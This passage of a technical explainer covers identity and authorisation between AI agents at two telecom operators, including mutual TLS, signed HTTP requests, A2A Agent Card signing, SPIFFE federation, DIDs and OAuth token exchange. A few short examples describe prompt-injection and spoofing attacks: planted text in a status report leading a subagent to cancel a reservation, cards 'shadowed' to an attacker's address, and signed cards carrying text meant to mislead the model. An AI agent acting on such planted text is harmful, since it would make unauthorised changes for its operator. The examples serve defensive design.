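The signatures cover the temporary keys, which are new for each connection, so a recording of one connection can't be used to open another. B's agent can then attribute every request on this connection to A's agent, and encryption hides the requests from anyone in between.

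Checks like these compare SPIFFE names, whereas a browser compares web addresses. According to the minutes of the IETF's WIMSE session, it was still undecided in July 2026 whether workload certificates should also contain a web address. Each side also needs the other's root certificate before it starts. SPIFFE has a way for two trust domains to exchange root certificates, but Ni and Liu (2026) point out that the two organisations have to set it up beforehand.

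### When a proxy ends the connection

B probably won't let A connect directly to its network agent, because large organisations usually put a gateway in front of their services to filter traffic and spread the load. A's TLS connection ends at the gateway, which decrypts the request and sends it to B's agent over another connection, using the gateway's own certificate. Every request therefore reaches the agent under the identity `spiffe://operator-b.example/gateway`, whether A or another company sent it.

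The gateway could add a line with A's name to the request. B's agent would then have to trust the gateway completely, and an attacker who found another route to B's agent could write the same line. A's agent can avoid this by signing each request, so that the proof is part of the request rather than the connection.

WIMSE has two ways to do this. With a Workload Proof Token, A's agent sends its identity token plus a small document that it signs with its private key. This contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token. B's agent checks that:

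- A's issuing authority signed the identity token, which has not expired;
- the public key in the identity token verifies the signature on the proof token;
- the hash in the proof token matches the identity token;
- B is the intended recipient, the proof token has not expired, and its unique number is new.

These checks stop a thief who has copied both tokens from a log, but not a dishonest gateway. The standard fields that Kasselman and colleagues list do not include a hash of the request's body, where A's agent states the bandwidth it is requesting. The gateway could therefore pass on a genuine proof token and change the bandwidth from 200 to 2,000. In one common form of A2A, every message goes to the same web address and the operation is also in the body, so the address would not protect much either.

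HTTP message signatures solve this problem. A's agent computes a hash of the body, puts it in a header, and signs that header together with the method (POST), the path and the identity token. If the gateway changes one digit in the body, the hash no longer matches, and if it also replaces the hash, signature verification fails.

However, the signature must stay valid after harmless changes to the request. Gateways often rewrite a request's address when forwarding it, which would break a signature over the host name. But a signature that covers only the path would also verify on any other server with the same path. The WIMSE draft solves this by naming the intended recipient separately. Sheffer (2026) announced in April that this name had moved from an HTTP header to the signature's parameters.

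Replies need protection too. Suppose A's agent asks for 10 megabits per second and then for 200, and B grants the small request and refuses the large one. A malicious gateway could swap the two replies, and both signatures would still be valid. Under a change that Sheffer presented in July, B includes the random number from A's request in the signature on its reply, so A can match each reply to its request. Signing replies is optional. When someone at the IETF session asked whether an attacker could strip the signature off, Sheffer answered that this was a matter of configuration. A and B would need to agree in advance to reject unsigned replies.

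| | Mutual TLS | Proof token | HTTP message signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What A's agent signs | Data from the connection | Recipient, expiry, unique number, hash of the identity token | Recipient, method, path, hash of the body, identity token |
| B's agent can identify A behind a gateway | No | Yes | Yes |
| B's agent notices if the gateway changes the bandwidth | No | No | Yes |
| Hides the request from eavesdroppers | Yes | No | No |

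For this kind of request, mutual TLS on each connection plus an HTTP message signature looks like the best combination. But if B runs several copies of its agent behind the gateway, those copies must share one record of the unique numbers they have already received. Otherwise an attacker can resend a recorded request to a different copy and reserve another 200 megabits per second in A's name.

Neither format was a finished standard in autumn 2026. In early September, members of the IETF group were still debating the HTTP signature draft on their mailing list during its last call for comments.

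### Can TLS keep up with agents?

Mutual TLS is probably fast enough for AI agents, even though networks have to react to faults quickly and agents may talk to many partners at once. If a round trip takes 30 milliseconds, opening a connection takes about 60 milliseconds, half of it for TLS, while a single step by a language model often takes a few seconds. Later requests on the same connection don't repeat the opening exchange.

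Scale doesn't look like a problem either. If B's controller keeps a connection open to each of 50,000 device agents, and each connection takes 50 kilobytes of memory, the total is 2.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary server. After a restart, all 50,000 agents would reconnect at once. If one processor core handles 1,000 new connections a second, eight cores would reconnect them all in about six seconds. The fastest repairs need no new connection, because an agent on the router makes them under a policy it already has.

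Long connections are a more serious problem because TLS checks certificates when a connection opens and normally not again. If A's agent has a one-hour certificate and keeps its connection open for six hours, B relies on an expired certificate for five of them, and cancelling the agent has no effect in the meantime. This will be common because A2A tasks can run for hours while one agent streams updates to the other. Sheffer asked in the review how AIMS applies to such sessions, and the July text doesn't explain this. B can close each connection when the certificate expires, or check a fresh signature on every request that would change a router.

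Mutual TLS therefore suits controllers, routers and other well-powered machines with a direct connection. It is less suitable behind gateways and on long streams, and battery-powered sensors need something more compact.

### Keys that stay in hardware

When SPIRE hands a private key to A's agent, the key sits in the program's memory, where malicious code on the same machine might copy it. Kasselman and colleagues note that a security chip reduces this risk but don't require one. The Agent Authenticator, which independent researcher Ganesan published in November 2026, is designed around hardware. It borrows from passkeys, the login keys that phones and laptops keep in secure hardware and use after a fingerprint or PIN. Passkeys don't work unchanged for agents because a person has to approve every login.

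In this design the agent never holds a long-term key. A separate program, the authenticator, runs with privileges that the agent lacks and keeps the keys in a security chip. Ganesan treats the entire agent as untrusted, including any programs it starts, which goes further than the AIMS rule about the model. Applied to A and B, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The authenticator creates a key that works only with B's service, and sends B signed evidence of how well the hardware protects it.
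2. One of A's engineers reads a plain-language summary of what the agent may do with B, and signs it with their own passkey. Ganesan calls this signed statement a mandate.
3. When the agent wants to make a reservation, the authenticator checks it against the mandate. It then signs a random challenge from B together with the requested action, B's address and a counter that rises with every signature.
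4. If the mandate lists this action as sensitive, the engineer's phone displays it, and the engineer signs that one action.
5. B verifies all of this and issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key.

B's address in step 3 comes from the live TLS connection, not from the model. If planted text sent A's agent to an impostor's server, the authenticator would have no key for that server. Browsers protect people from fake banking sites in the same way, because they will not use a passkey on an address that doesn't match.

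B also learns how far to trust the key, on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, the key is kept in ordinary software. At level 1, it is in the operating system's key store, without separate hardware. At level 2, it is in a dedicated security chip, and at level 3, it is in a protected area of the processor that also isolates the agent's code. B could require level 2 for reservations without understanding each manufacturer's evidence.

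Ganesan has not built a full version, so there are no measurements, and the security analysis is informal. One weakness is that a chip generally can't identify which program is requesting a signature, though it can keep the key from leaving the machine. The authenticator has to identify the program in software, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat that check. Ganesan also worries that people will approve prompts without reading them.

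The design is meant for coding agents on developers' laptops and in the cloud, and some of it would suit networks badly. Each mandate covers one key, so 50,000 device agents would need 50,000 signatures, which would take 139 hours at ten seconds each. Agents can pass narrower mandates to other agents, so an engineer could perhaps sign one for the controller's agent and let it supply the rest. The rising counter could also cause trouble. B treats a number that fails to rise as a sign that someone has cloned the key, and revokes the credential. But two requests that A's agent sends at almost the same moment can arrive out of order, and A would then be locked out even though nobody had cloned its key.

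Still, an operator that already uses SPIFFE could adopt just the core idea and keep its agents' keys in a security chip, without mandates or phone approvals.

### What counts as one agent?

A may run ten copies of its network agent. The WIMSE group defines a workload as software that may have one or more running instances, so all ten copies can share the name `network-agent` while each has its own key and certificate. B can then write one set of rules for that name. But if one copy goes wrong, B can block only the name, which blocks all ten copies.

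A could give each copy its own name, such as `network-agent/7`, and B's rules could cover every name that starts with `network-agent/`. Alternatively, B could record the serial number of each certificate, and A could look up which copy received it. With hourly certificates, A would have to keep at least 24 records a day for each copy, for as long as anyone might ask about them.

The problem is worse when a platform hosts agents for many customers. A service that uses OAuth often receives only the platform's identifier, so it can't limit, investigate or block one agent without affecting the others. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that access tokens identify the particular instance, and that the login service also be told which platform, model and runtime environment the instance uses. In *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), Carleton, who works at Anthropic,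 proposes that the platform sign a statement containing an opaque identifier for the agent, which must never be reassigned. This also helps address the objection in Sheffer's review that a company renting an agent can't inspect it or install credentials in it as AIMS assumes. However, B would then have to trust the platform to identify the calling agent correctly.

When several AI agents share a host or an outgoing gateway, a network operator can't reliably tell which of them produced a given stream of traffic, according to *Use Cases and Requirements for Network Admission of AI Agent Instances* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF. Signed requests don't solve this, because only the service that receives a request checks the signature, after the traffic has already crossed the network.

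Many agents split a job by creating subagents, each with its own instructions. At the July WIMSE session, Karthik Rampalli said that subagents typically use the credentials of the agent that created them, so the other side sees only the parent. Suppose A's agent creates a subagent only to ask B every minute how much of the reserved bandwidth is in use. Text planted in one of B's status reports could lead that subagent to cancel a reservation, and B would have no reason to refuse because the request would appear to come from the parent.

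One remedy is to give the subagent its own name and certificate, with permission only to read. If each of 50,000 agents created ten subagents an hour, the authority would have to issue another 139 certificates a second, some for programs that finish within a minute. A harder problem is that a subagent is often another conversation with the model inside the same running program. SPIRE identifies processes, so it can't distinguish that subagent from its parent, and malicious code in the program could use either one's key. A would have to run the subagent as a separate process or use OAuth to show the difference in the permissions sent with each request.

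People in the standards groups disagree about what counts as an agent or a workload. One participant at the July session opposed adopting AIMS because it conflates the two definitions, and another doubted that a program with only a client identifier and a secret is a workload at all. The OAuth and WIMSE groups returned to the question in a joint session at the IETF's November 2026 meeting. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the session covered the difference between the identity of a piece of software and that of one running instance, and uses the subagent as an example of where the difference matters.

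Flanagan also warns against identifying an agent more precisely than a service needs, because precise identifiers make it easier to link the agent's activities to each other and to the person behind it. Between two operators, the concern is more commercial than personal. If A gives every copy and subagent its own name, B can count them, see when they restart, and perhaps work out which of A's customers each one serves. A could avoid most of this by using opaque instance names and keeping their meanings private.

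## How can developers in different organisations verify each other's agents?

A certificate from A's issuing authority is useful to B only if B already trusts that authority. A and B don't share a login service that could confirm each one's identity to the other, so their developers have to agree on what evidence each will accept and how each will learn that the evidence is no longer valid. A2A covers part of this with the Agent Card, a file in which developers describe an agent to potential callers.

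### What an Agent Card contains

A's agent needs B's card before its first request, because the card gives the address for requests and the login methods B accepts. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines the card's fields. The table shows the main ones, with example values for B.

| Field | Required | What B might enter |
|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description`, `version` | Yes | "Operator B network agent", a sentence on its purpose, "3.1.0" |
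| `supportedInterfaces` | Yes | One or more web addresses, each with a message format and A2A version, in order of preference |
| `skills` | Yes | "Reserve bandwidth", with a description and search tags |
| `capabilities` | Yes | Whether the agent can stream updates or send notifications |
| `provider` | No | "Operator B" and its website |
| `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements` | No | Mutual TLS |
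| `signatures` | No | One or more signatures over the rest of the card |

Everything that bears on identity is optional: the provider, the login methods and the signatures. For login, B can choose among API keys, standard web authentication such as bearer tokens, OAuth, OpenID Connect (a login system built on OAuth) and mutual TLS. B's agent must then authenticate every request. But A has to get its credential "out-of-band", meaning outside A2A, which is the hard part for two companies with no shared login service.

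The card describes only the agent that receives requests, so A can use it to recognise B. B has to identify A from the credential on A's request.

In the operators' own draft, Lopez and colleagues print sample cards for the two agents in their video-meeting example, and neither card includes the optional signature or authentication requirement. The cards are only illustrations, for agents inside a single operator, and the draft's security section does call for authentication. Still, anyone who copied them would publish agents that change network settings without telling callers to log in. The samples also use a layout that A2A has since replaced. Outdated layouts seem to be common, since API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found that of 65 organisations that publish a card, only ten have one that a standard client can read.

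### Where A finds the card

B can publish its card at a fixed path on its own domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, list it in a catalogue, or send it to A. The A2A Project's 2025 page *Agent Discovery in A2A* recommends the fixed path for agents that anyone may look up and direct configuration for partners who already know each other, so direct configuration suits A and B better. The page still gives the older path, `/.well-known/agent.json`, so a client written in early 2025 may look in the wrong place.

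B may not want everyone to see what its network agent can do. It can publish a short card and offer callers who have logged in an "extended" one that includes the reservation skill.

When A downloads the card over HTTPS, the web certificate already shows that it came from B's domain. But *Card Signing*, from the documentation of the agent-building framework AG2, explains that TLS authenticates a connection, whereas a signature stays with the card when someone stores it on disk or passes it through a catalogue. A signature also helps if an attacker breaks into B's web server but can't reach the signing key.

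### How B signs the card and A checks it

The first versions of A2A had no card signing. Version 0.3, which Google released on 31 July 2025, added it (Surapaneni and Stephens, 2025, *Announcing a complete developer toolkit for scaling A2A agents on Google Cloud*). The first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026 (Google, 2026, *A year of open collaboration*). *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide on the website of the foundation that hosts the protocol, explains that 0.3 introduced the `signatures` field and 1.0 specified exactly how to produce and check its contents. Signing is still optional.

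Two programs can write the same JSON data with different field order or spacing. A signature covers the exact bytes, so a signature made over one version won't match the other. RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, removes these differences by sorting the field names, deleting unnecessary spaces and writing numbers in a uniform way.

A2A adds a rule about default values because some A2A software sends cards in a binary format that may omit them. The signer removes empty optional lists before signing but keeps required fields, even when they are empty. If A's and B's software handled even one empty list differently, a genuine card would fail the signature check.

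B's software then signs the card with a JSON Web Signature (RFC 7515):

1. It removes the `signatures` field and the default values, and writes the rest in canonical form. Call the result *c*.
2. It writes a short header *h* with the signature algorithm, an identifier for the key (`kid`) and, if B likes, a web address from which to download the public key (`jku`).
3. It computes *s* = Sign(private key, E(*h*) ‖ "." ‖ E(*c*)), where E is an encoding that turns bytes into plain letters and digits.
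4. It puts the encoded header and *s* into the `signatures` field.

A's software rebuilds *c* from the card it received, finds the public key and runs Verify. The signature covers the header as well as the card, so changing the algorithm or the key's address invalidates the signature.

The official Python and JavaScript libraries for A2A include this, so developers don't have to write it themselves. The most common mistake is probably editing the card after signing it. For example, AG2's server sets some of the card's capability flags when it starts, and it won't run if that would invalidate an existing signature.

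### Why a valid signature is not enough

Suppose an attacker copies B's card, replaces B's address with that of their own server, signs the result with their own key and puts a link to that key in the header. A's software follows the link, downloads the attacker's key and runs Verify, which succeeds even though nothing connects that key to B. Ghumare reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, uses the term "shadowing" for copying a trusted card and changing its address.

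The specification's sample card doesn't make clear whose key to accept either. The provider's website is at `examplegeoservices.com`, while the header points to a key at `example.com`, where the agent also has its address. A rule that accepts any key from the agent's own domain would accept this card, but it would also accept the attacker's, because the attacker controls both the agent's address and the key's. A has to rely on something it knew before it saw the card, such as its partner's domain, `operator-b.example`.

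*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, from the gateway vendor API7, lists what such a policy has to settle: which issuers to accept, how to get their keys, which algorithms to allow and what to do about revocation. For A, sensible answers would be:

- A keeps its own list of keys and ignores the link in the header unless the address is on that list. AG2's example code does the simplest version of this, always checking against one public key that the developer supplied.
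- Each key on the list is good for one company. Otherwise operator C, whose key A also accepts, could sign a card that gives "Operator B" as the provider.
- A rejects unsigned cards, because an attacker could otherwise just delete the signature. AG2 does this as soon as a developer switches verification on.
- A allows only the algorithms it expects. Some software uses whichever algorithm the header names, so an attacker can name one that relies on a shared secret and use B's public key, which everyone has, as the secret.

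Keys also need replacing. For a planned change, B can sign the card with both the old and new keys for a while, since A needs only one valid signature. B has to get the new key onto A's list before dropping the old one, and keep both signatures until A's stored copies have expired. If the old key is stolen, A should delete it at once, even if it can't check B's card until the new key arrives, because the thief's cards would pass for as long as A accepted the old key.

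The specification forbids the use of revoked keys but doesn't provide a way to announce that a key has been revoked, so how A learns of the theft depends on how it gets B's keys. If A downloads them regularly from an approved address, B can remove the stolen key there and A will notice at the next download. If A keeps a fixed copy, B has to tell A directly. The fixed copy is safer if an attacker takes over B's website, but slower to update when B needs to change a key.

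Cards have no expiry date. If B moves its agent to a new server and gives up the old address, a cloud provider may assign that address to someone else. That person can circulate B's old card, whose signature is still valid, and receive A's requests. B can withdraw the old card only by retiring the key that signed it, which also invalidates every other card signed with that key. Mutual TLS would catch this, because the new owner of the address doesn't have B's certificate. A could also refuse any card with a lower version number than one it has already accepted.

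Even with these measures, A can confirm only that B's developers published the card. Otsuka and colleagues point out that cards are self-declared and no third party checks their contents, so B's card can list any skill. A correctly signed card can also contain text written to mislead A's model. B still has no way to recognise A. For that, the two companies need some basis for trusting each other's credentials.

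### Exchanging trust roots

The most direct way for two companies to verify each other's agents is for each to give the other what it needs to check its certificates. In SPIFFE, every trust domain has a "bundle", a file with its root certificates and the public keys that verify its tokens. Once the companies have swapped bundles, which SPIFFE calls federation, each company's agents can check any certificate issued by the other's authority.

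B's software applies A's bundle only to names that start with `spiffe://operator-a.example/`. If someone at A issued a certificate for an agent of operator C, or for one of B's own agents, B would reject it. Web browsers are much less strict, because they accept many certificate authorities, most of which can issue a certificate for almost any website.

In this scheme, each company vouches for its own software instead of relying on a third party. A newcomer has to run an issuing authority and reach an agreement with every partner. This is manageable with a few partners, but the number of agreements grows quickly. If every pair in a group of *n* operators exchanges bundles, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, which is 45 for ten operators and 4,950 for a hundred.

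After the first exchange, updates can be automatic. A publishes its bundle at a fixed address and adds each new root some time before using it, and B's server downloads the file at regular intervals. B can protect the download with a certificate signed by the old root, so nobody needs to check each update by hand. But if B's downloads fail unnoticed, all of A's agents will fail authentication with B when A switches to the new root.

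B can end the relationship by deleting A's bundle, after which every new connection from A fails. A can withdraw a single agent by not renewing its certificate. The worst failure is a break-in at A's issuing authority, which would let an attacker create agents with any name in A's domain, and B couldn't tell them from real ones. B can limit the damage a little by accepting only the exact name `spiffe://operator-a.example/network-agent`, so that a certificate for A's billing software, for example, can't be used to reserve bandwidth. This is worth doing anyway, because A's bundle authenticates all of A's software, and most of it has no reason to connect to B.

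### Domain names and agent directories

Companies that have no agreement with each other can fall back on domain names, which nearly all of them already own. A newcomer registers a domain, gets a web certificate and publishes an agent card. The registrar records who controls the name, and the certificate authority checks that the certificate applicant controls it.

Several proposals would make agents easier to find this way. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* describes a draft under which a domain publishes one catalogue, `/.well-known/ai-catalog.json`, listing all its A2A agents and MCP servers. TinyFish's *The discovery problem no one has solved* describes an IETF draft that would put agents' capabilities into the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into addresses. Any program could then look them up with standard DNS queries.

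These schemes are mainly for finding agents, and finding B's agent is easier than knowing whether to trust it. The IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), another draft, distinguishes discovery before a task starts, for example from a fixed DNS name, from discovery during a task, when the agent finds that it needs something and queries a directory. A developer can check a fixed name in advance, but an agent that queries a directory during a task may choose a partner that no person at its company has heard of. TinyFish considers it an unsolved problem how an agent finds a service it has never encountered, run by an organisation with which it has no relationship.

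A domain check proves only that someone controls the name. Anyone can register `operatorb.example` and get a valid certificate for it, and a model choosing from search results may select it instead of `operator-b.example`. Domain registrations also lapse, and the next owner of a name inherits any trust other companies placed in it. An attacker who takes over B's DNS account can get a new certificate for the real name and replace both the card and the key that verifies it. Every check based on the domain will then pass. B might find out from the public logs where certificate authorities record new certificates, if somebody is watching them.

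Revocation is slow because organisations keep copies of each other's cards, just as DNS resolvers keep copies of records for speed. If A stores B's card for 24 hours, it may keep using the card for up to a day after B takes it down. A can block B's domain at any time but has no quick way to warn others.

Domain names are nevertheless hard to avoid. Trust domains are often named after them, companies usually publish SPIFFE bundles at web addresses, and the link to a card-signing key is also a web address. So a company that has chosen another method may still depend on its DNS account.

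### Decentralised identifiers and credentials

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its owner creates without asking a central provider. Anyone can look it up and get a small document with the owner's public keys. Because anyone can create a DID, you can learn little about its owner from the name alone. DIDs therefore usually come with verifiable credentials, which are statements about the owner that an issuer has signed. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has standardised both.

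Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, built such a system for AI agents, with the DIDs recorded on a blockchain. If A adopted it:

1. A's developers would create two key pairs. An administrative key changes the DID document, and an operational key, which the agent uses from day to day, signs messages. If someone stole the operational key, A could replace it with the administrative one.
2. The agent would ask one or more issuers for credentials. An issuer checks who runs the agent, which model it uses and whether its tools work, and it may record a benchmark score.
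3. When the two agents meet, B's agent sends a random number. A's agent returns it with the credentials, under a signature from its operational key.
4. B's agent looks up A's DID, checks the signature and the random number, and confirms that the credentials are genuine, unexpired and about this agent. It also checks that the issuers are on B's own list of trusted issuers.

The list in step 4 matters most because B learns nothing useful about A until an issuer that B trusts has vouched for A, although the paper's full title calls the authentication "trustless". B's developers therefore face the same decision as with card-signing keys, except that they choose issuers instead of partners. Choosing issuers saves work if many operators accept the same few, but as far as the published proposals show, no such group of issuers exists for network agents. The security proof also assumes that issuers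 behave correctly. To confirm who runs an agent, an issuer may consult a registry or a DID published on a website with a verified domain, which brings back the weaknesses of domain names.

Some of the issuer's checks go beyond anything in an ordinary certificate. To confirm the model, the issuer sends a fresh prompt and checks the reply for a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern. This works only if the model's developer has built in a watermark that outsiders can detect. Otsuka and colleagues mention another approach, in which the DID document includes a hash of the model's parameters, so changing the model invalidates the identity. A couldn't use this approach if it rented its model from another company, because it would never see the parameters.

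Xu and colleagues also want B to test the agent's condition at the moment of contact. In their "readiness probe", B's agent sets a small task, such as summarising a text, fetching today's date and computing a hash, and measures how long the answer takes. The result is decent evidence that something at the other end works, but weaker evidence about the particular agent, which could pass the task to a better one and return the answer. The proof defines readiness as whatever an outsider can observe, so the theorem is true but does not rule out this substitution.

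In a second test, both agents hash their records of the conversation and compare the results. I expect this to be more useful than the first for A and B, who could run it before the reservation takes effect to check that both have recorded 200 megabits per second. The test requires them to store the shared messages in exactly the same format and leave out their private notes.

The team ran AgentDID on Sepolia, a public test network for the Ethereum blockchain. Latency was in the range of seconds, and fees stayed below one US dollar. Test network currency has no market value, so the dollar figure is a conversion that would change with prices on the real network. For two operators with one agent each, these fees are trivial. But if B registered 50,000 device agents at close to a dollar each, it would pay nearly $50,000. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable for a bandwidth reservation, but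 not for rerouting traffic around a broken link.

A can replace a stolen operational key by updating its DID document. Withdrawing a credential is harder for its issuer, because the checks in step 4 cover expiry dates but don't include a list of revoked credentials. W3C has a separate standard for such lists, which an operator could add. If A loses the administrative key, nobody can restore it, because the design has no central provider.

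### Registries and company credentials

A registry is a catalogue whose operator decides who is listed. If a telecoms association ran one and checked every applicant, a newcomer would apply once and all members could find and trust its agents. The operator could remove a member that misbehaved, and members who looked up their partners regularly would soon notice the removal.

The A2A Project leaves agent registration outside the A2A protocol, and its 2025 page notes that there is no standard interface for querying a registry. Ghumare confirms that version 1.0 still has no standard registry. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* says that consolidating the various registry efforts is on the roadmap. Until then, a registry listing can mean anything from a thorough check of the agent to a completed web form. A registry that stores cards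 is also an attractive target for attackers, so A should verify a card from a registry as carefully as one from anywhere else. AG2 does this, and also verifies cards loaded from its own disk.

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem, identifying the company on the other side of a trade. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a system of 20-character company codes called LEIs. Its verifiable LEI, or vLEI, puts the code in a signed credential. GLEIF accredits issuers, which check a company and the people who represent it before giving the company a credential that anyone can trace back to GLEIF. People can also receive credentials for their roles in the company, and an issuer can revoke any of these credentials if, for instance, someone leaves.

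This would tell B which organisation is responsible, in a form that a court would understand. It would not by itself show which software belongs to A. Someone with authority at A would also have to sign a statement that the key of `network-agent` is A's, and B would have to know how to check it. Identifying A would also not show that A is honest, since fraudsters can own genuine companies. The process takes some paperwork and an annual renewal of the LEI, which might burden a two-person company that writes agents for smart meters but would hardly affect a large operator.

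| | Who vouches | What a newcomer does | How trust ends | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged SPIFFE bundles | Each company, for its own agents | Runs an issuing authority and agrees bundles with each partner | The company stops renewing a certificate, or the partner deletes the bundle | A break-in at the authority yields convincing fake agents |
| Domain names and DNS directories | Registrars and web certificate authorities | Registers a domain and publishes a card | The owner removes the card or key, and stored copies expire later | Lookalike, lapsed or hijacked names |
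| DIDs with credentials | Issuers on the verifier's list | Creates a DID and gets an accepted issuer to check it | The owner replaces the key, or credentials expire | Companies accept different issuers, or an owner loses the administrative key |
| Registry or vLEI | The registry's operator, or an issuer that GLEIF accredited | Applies and proves who it is | The operator deletes the entry, or the issuer revokes the credential | Lax checks, or no link between the company and its agent |

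A and B already have a contract and know each other's engineers, so exchanging SPIFFE bundles suits them best. It needs no outside party, works in both directions and uses certificates the agents already have. The other methods are more useful to companies that have never met. The methods can also be combined. For example, B could use a vLEI to establish that a new customer is a real company, then exchange bundles with it. Lopez and colleagues don't choose a method and say only that operators may need standard practices for establishing trust between domains.

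### A procedure for two operators

The developers at A and B could set this up in a few days. The first five steps happen once.

1. A sends B its trust domain name, its SPIFFE bundle, the address where it will publish updates, and the exact name of the agent that may request bandwidth, `spiffe://operator-a.example/network-agent`.
2. B sends A the same information about its own agent and gateway, together with its Agent Card and the public key that verifies the card.
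3. They agree in writing to use mutual TLS with signed requests and signed replies, and settle which algorithms they allow, how long certificates last (one hour, say) and how long A may store the card. Each gives the other a telephone number that someone answers day and night.
4. An engineer at each company phones the other, using a number from the existing contract. The engineer reads out the SHA-256 fingerprint of each bundle and key that arrived, and the colleague at the other end compares it with the original.
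5. Both sides enter the confirmed values into their agents' configuration. A's agent then makes a harmless request, such as asking how much bandwidth is free. A also sends a request from a program with a different name, to make sure that B refuses it.

The next four steps apply to every call, and ordinary code in the agents' programs carries them out, without involving the language model.

6. A's agent checks that its copy of B's card has not passed the agreed age, that the confirmed key verifies it, and that the address is in B's domain.
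7. A's agent connects, and checks that the certificate at the other end leads to B's root and has the name B supplied for its gateway. It then signs the request, including the bandwidth.
8. B's agent checks the identity token and the signed request, including its recipient, expiry time and unique number, and confirms that the name is exactly the one from step 1. Only then does B consider whether to allow the request.
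9. A's agent checks B's signature on the reply, and that the reply belongs to this request.

Either company can end the arrangement without the other's cooperation.

10. If A suspects one of its agents, it stops renewing the certificate and phones B. B blocks the agent's name immediately, so that it doesn't have to wait up to an hour for the certificate to expire.
11. If B wants nothing more to do with A, it deletes A's bundle, stops the automatic updates and closes all open connections. A does the same with B's bundle, and also deletes B's card and card-signing key.
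12. To resume after a theft, both go back to step 1 with new keys, including the phone call.

The call in step 4 protects against someone who has got into A's email and swapped the bundle for their own, so the phone number can't come from the email or the card. The engineer should call the known number and not trust an incoming call, because voices can now be cloned well enough that a familiar voice proves little. The first eight of the fingerprint's 64 characters are too few to read out. An attacker would need about four billion attempts to produce a key whose fingerprint starts with the same eight, which one ordinary server could manage in about a day. Reading out 32 characters makes this attack infeasible.

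Cutting A off stops new requests but doesn't undo old ones. If A's agent reserved 200 megabits per second until midnight and B deletes A's bundle at noon, the routers will hold the capacity for another twelve hours, because they have the reservation recorded only as a change by `controller-b`. Releasing it might disconnect an innocent customer of A's, and keeping it might leave a thief's reservation in place. The developers should settle when to release such reservations in the written agreement in step 3, and B's agent has to record which reservations came from A, or B won't be able to find them quickly.

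## How does a device know what a verified agent is allowed to do?

B's agent has verified that the request for 200 megabits per second came from `spiffe://operator-a.example/network-agent`. B's agent still has to decide whether A may have the bandwidth, and the router has to check that the order it receives is within what was approved. The authority starts with A's customer, who ordered the connection, and passes through A's agent, B's agent and a tool before it reaches the router. Each of them should get only the permission it needs for this job.

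### What an access token contains

OAuth, the standard behind web pages that ask whether an app may read your calendar, is the usual way to pass on limited permission. An authorization server decides what a program may do and gives it an access token, which the program sends with each request. The program never needs the password of the person it works for. Many authorization servers issue the token as signed JSON, and the one that A's agent presents to B's agent might contain these fields:

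| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `client_id` | The agent that uses the token | `spiffe://operator-a.example/network-agent` |
| `sub` (subject) | The person or system the agent acts for, or the agent itself if it acts for nobody else | `operator-a/customer-417` |
| `aud` (audience) | The service that may accept the token | `https://agent.operator-b.example` |
| `scope` | The permitted actions | `reservation:create` |
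| `exp` | The expiry time | Five minutes after issue |
| `cnf` | A fingerprint of the agent's public key | `8f66…` |

The audience prevents a service that receives the token from using it anywhere else, and the fingerprint prevents a thief from using it without A's private key. The scope is only a label that B defines, and `reservation:create` doesn't limit the amount. RFC 9396 adds a field for structured details, where B's authorization server could put the 200 megabits, the link and the midnight deadline.

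Even then, the token leaves out details that may matter legally. World Bank specialist Marie Eichholtzer discussed the same problem for government services in a November 2026 webinar, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. Eichholtzer said that a grant of authority should record, among other things, who granted it, whether the holder may act alone, and whether the holder may pass it on. The fields above cannot record any of these. Eichholtzer rated today's systems "strong" at authenticating the person who approves an action, but described confirming that the action falls within an agent's authority as "to be built".

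B can also issue an opaque token, a random string that means nothing to its holder. B's agent then has to check with the authorization server to find out what the token permits. This lets B cancel a permission immediately, but reservations stop whenever the authorization server is down.

### How A's agent gets a token from B

To delegate access to an agent, a person logs in on a web page and approves the request. The authorization server then gives the agent a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for a token, proving its identity with its own certificate. An agent acting for itself only authenticates, with no person involved. A's agent could do this at B's authorization server, but B would then know only which agent it was, not which customer it was acting for.

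A's customer has no account with B. For such cases Kasselman and colleagues recommend a procedure that links two authorization servers:

1. A's agent holds a token from A's own authorization server, with customer 417 as the subject.
2. It exchanges this token for a signed statement addressed to B's authorization server.
3. It presents the statement to B's authorization server.
4. B's server verifies A's signature, applies B's policy and issues the token in the table.

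A's internal token never leaves A, so B can't misuse it. B doesn't have to create accounts for A's customers, and A can't give itself rights on B's routers because B's server decides the scope. B needs the public key of A's authorization server, which A could share when the two companies exchange their SPIFFE bundles. A shorter variant relies on a login provider that both servers trust. Such a shared provider is common inside one company but not between two operators.

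### Why B's agent must not forward the token

B's agent decides to grant the request and calls a `reserve_bandwidth` tool on B's MCP server, which changes a router called `edge-7`. If B's agent sent A's token along with the call, which would be the easiest approach, the MCP server would hold a token that works at B's agent, and so would anyone who found it in the server's logs.

The July 2026 edition of the MCP specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires a client to specify which server it wants a token for, and requires the server to reject tokens issued for any other server. It also forbids a server from passing on the tokens it receives. Limiting a token to one server works only if the authorization server supports it.

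B's agent should use token exchange (RFC 8693) instead. It sends the token it received to B's authorization server, authenticates itself, and gets a new token. The subject is still customer 417, but the client is now B's agent, the audience is the MCP server, and the scope covers only reservations on `edge-7`. The new token can also list A's agent as an earlier actor. Under RFC 8693, a service may base its decision on the subject and the current actor, but not on earlier actors, which are listed only for information. B's authorization server therefore has to take A's limits into account when it sets the new scope.

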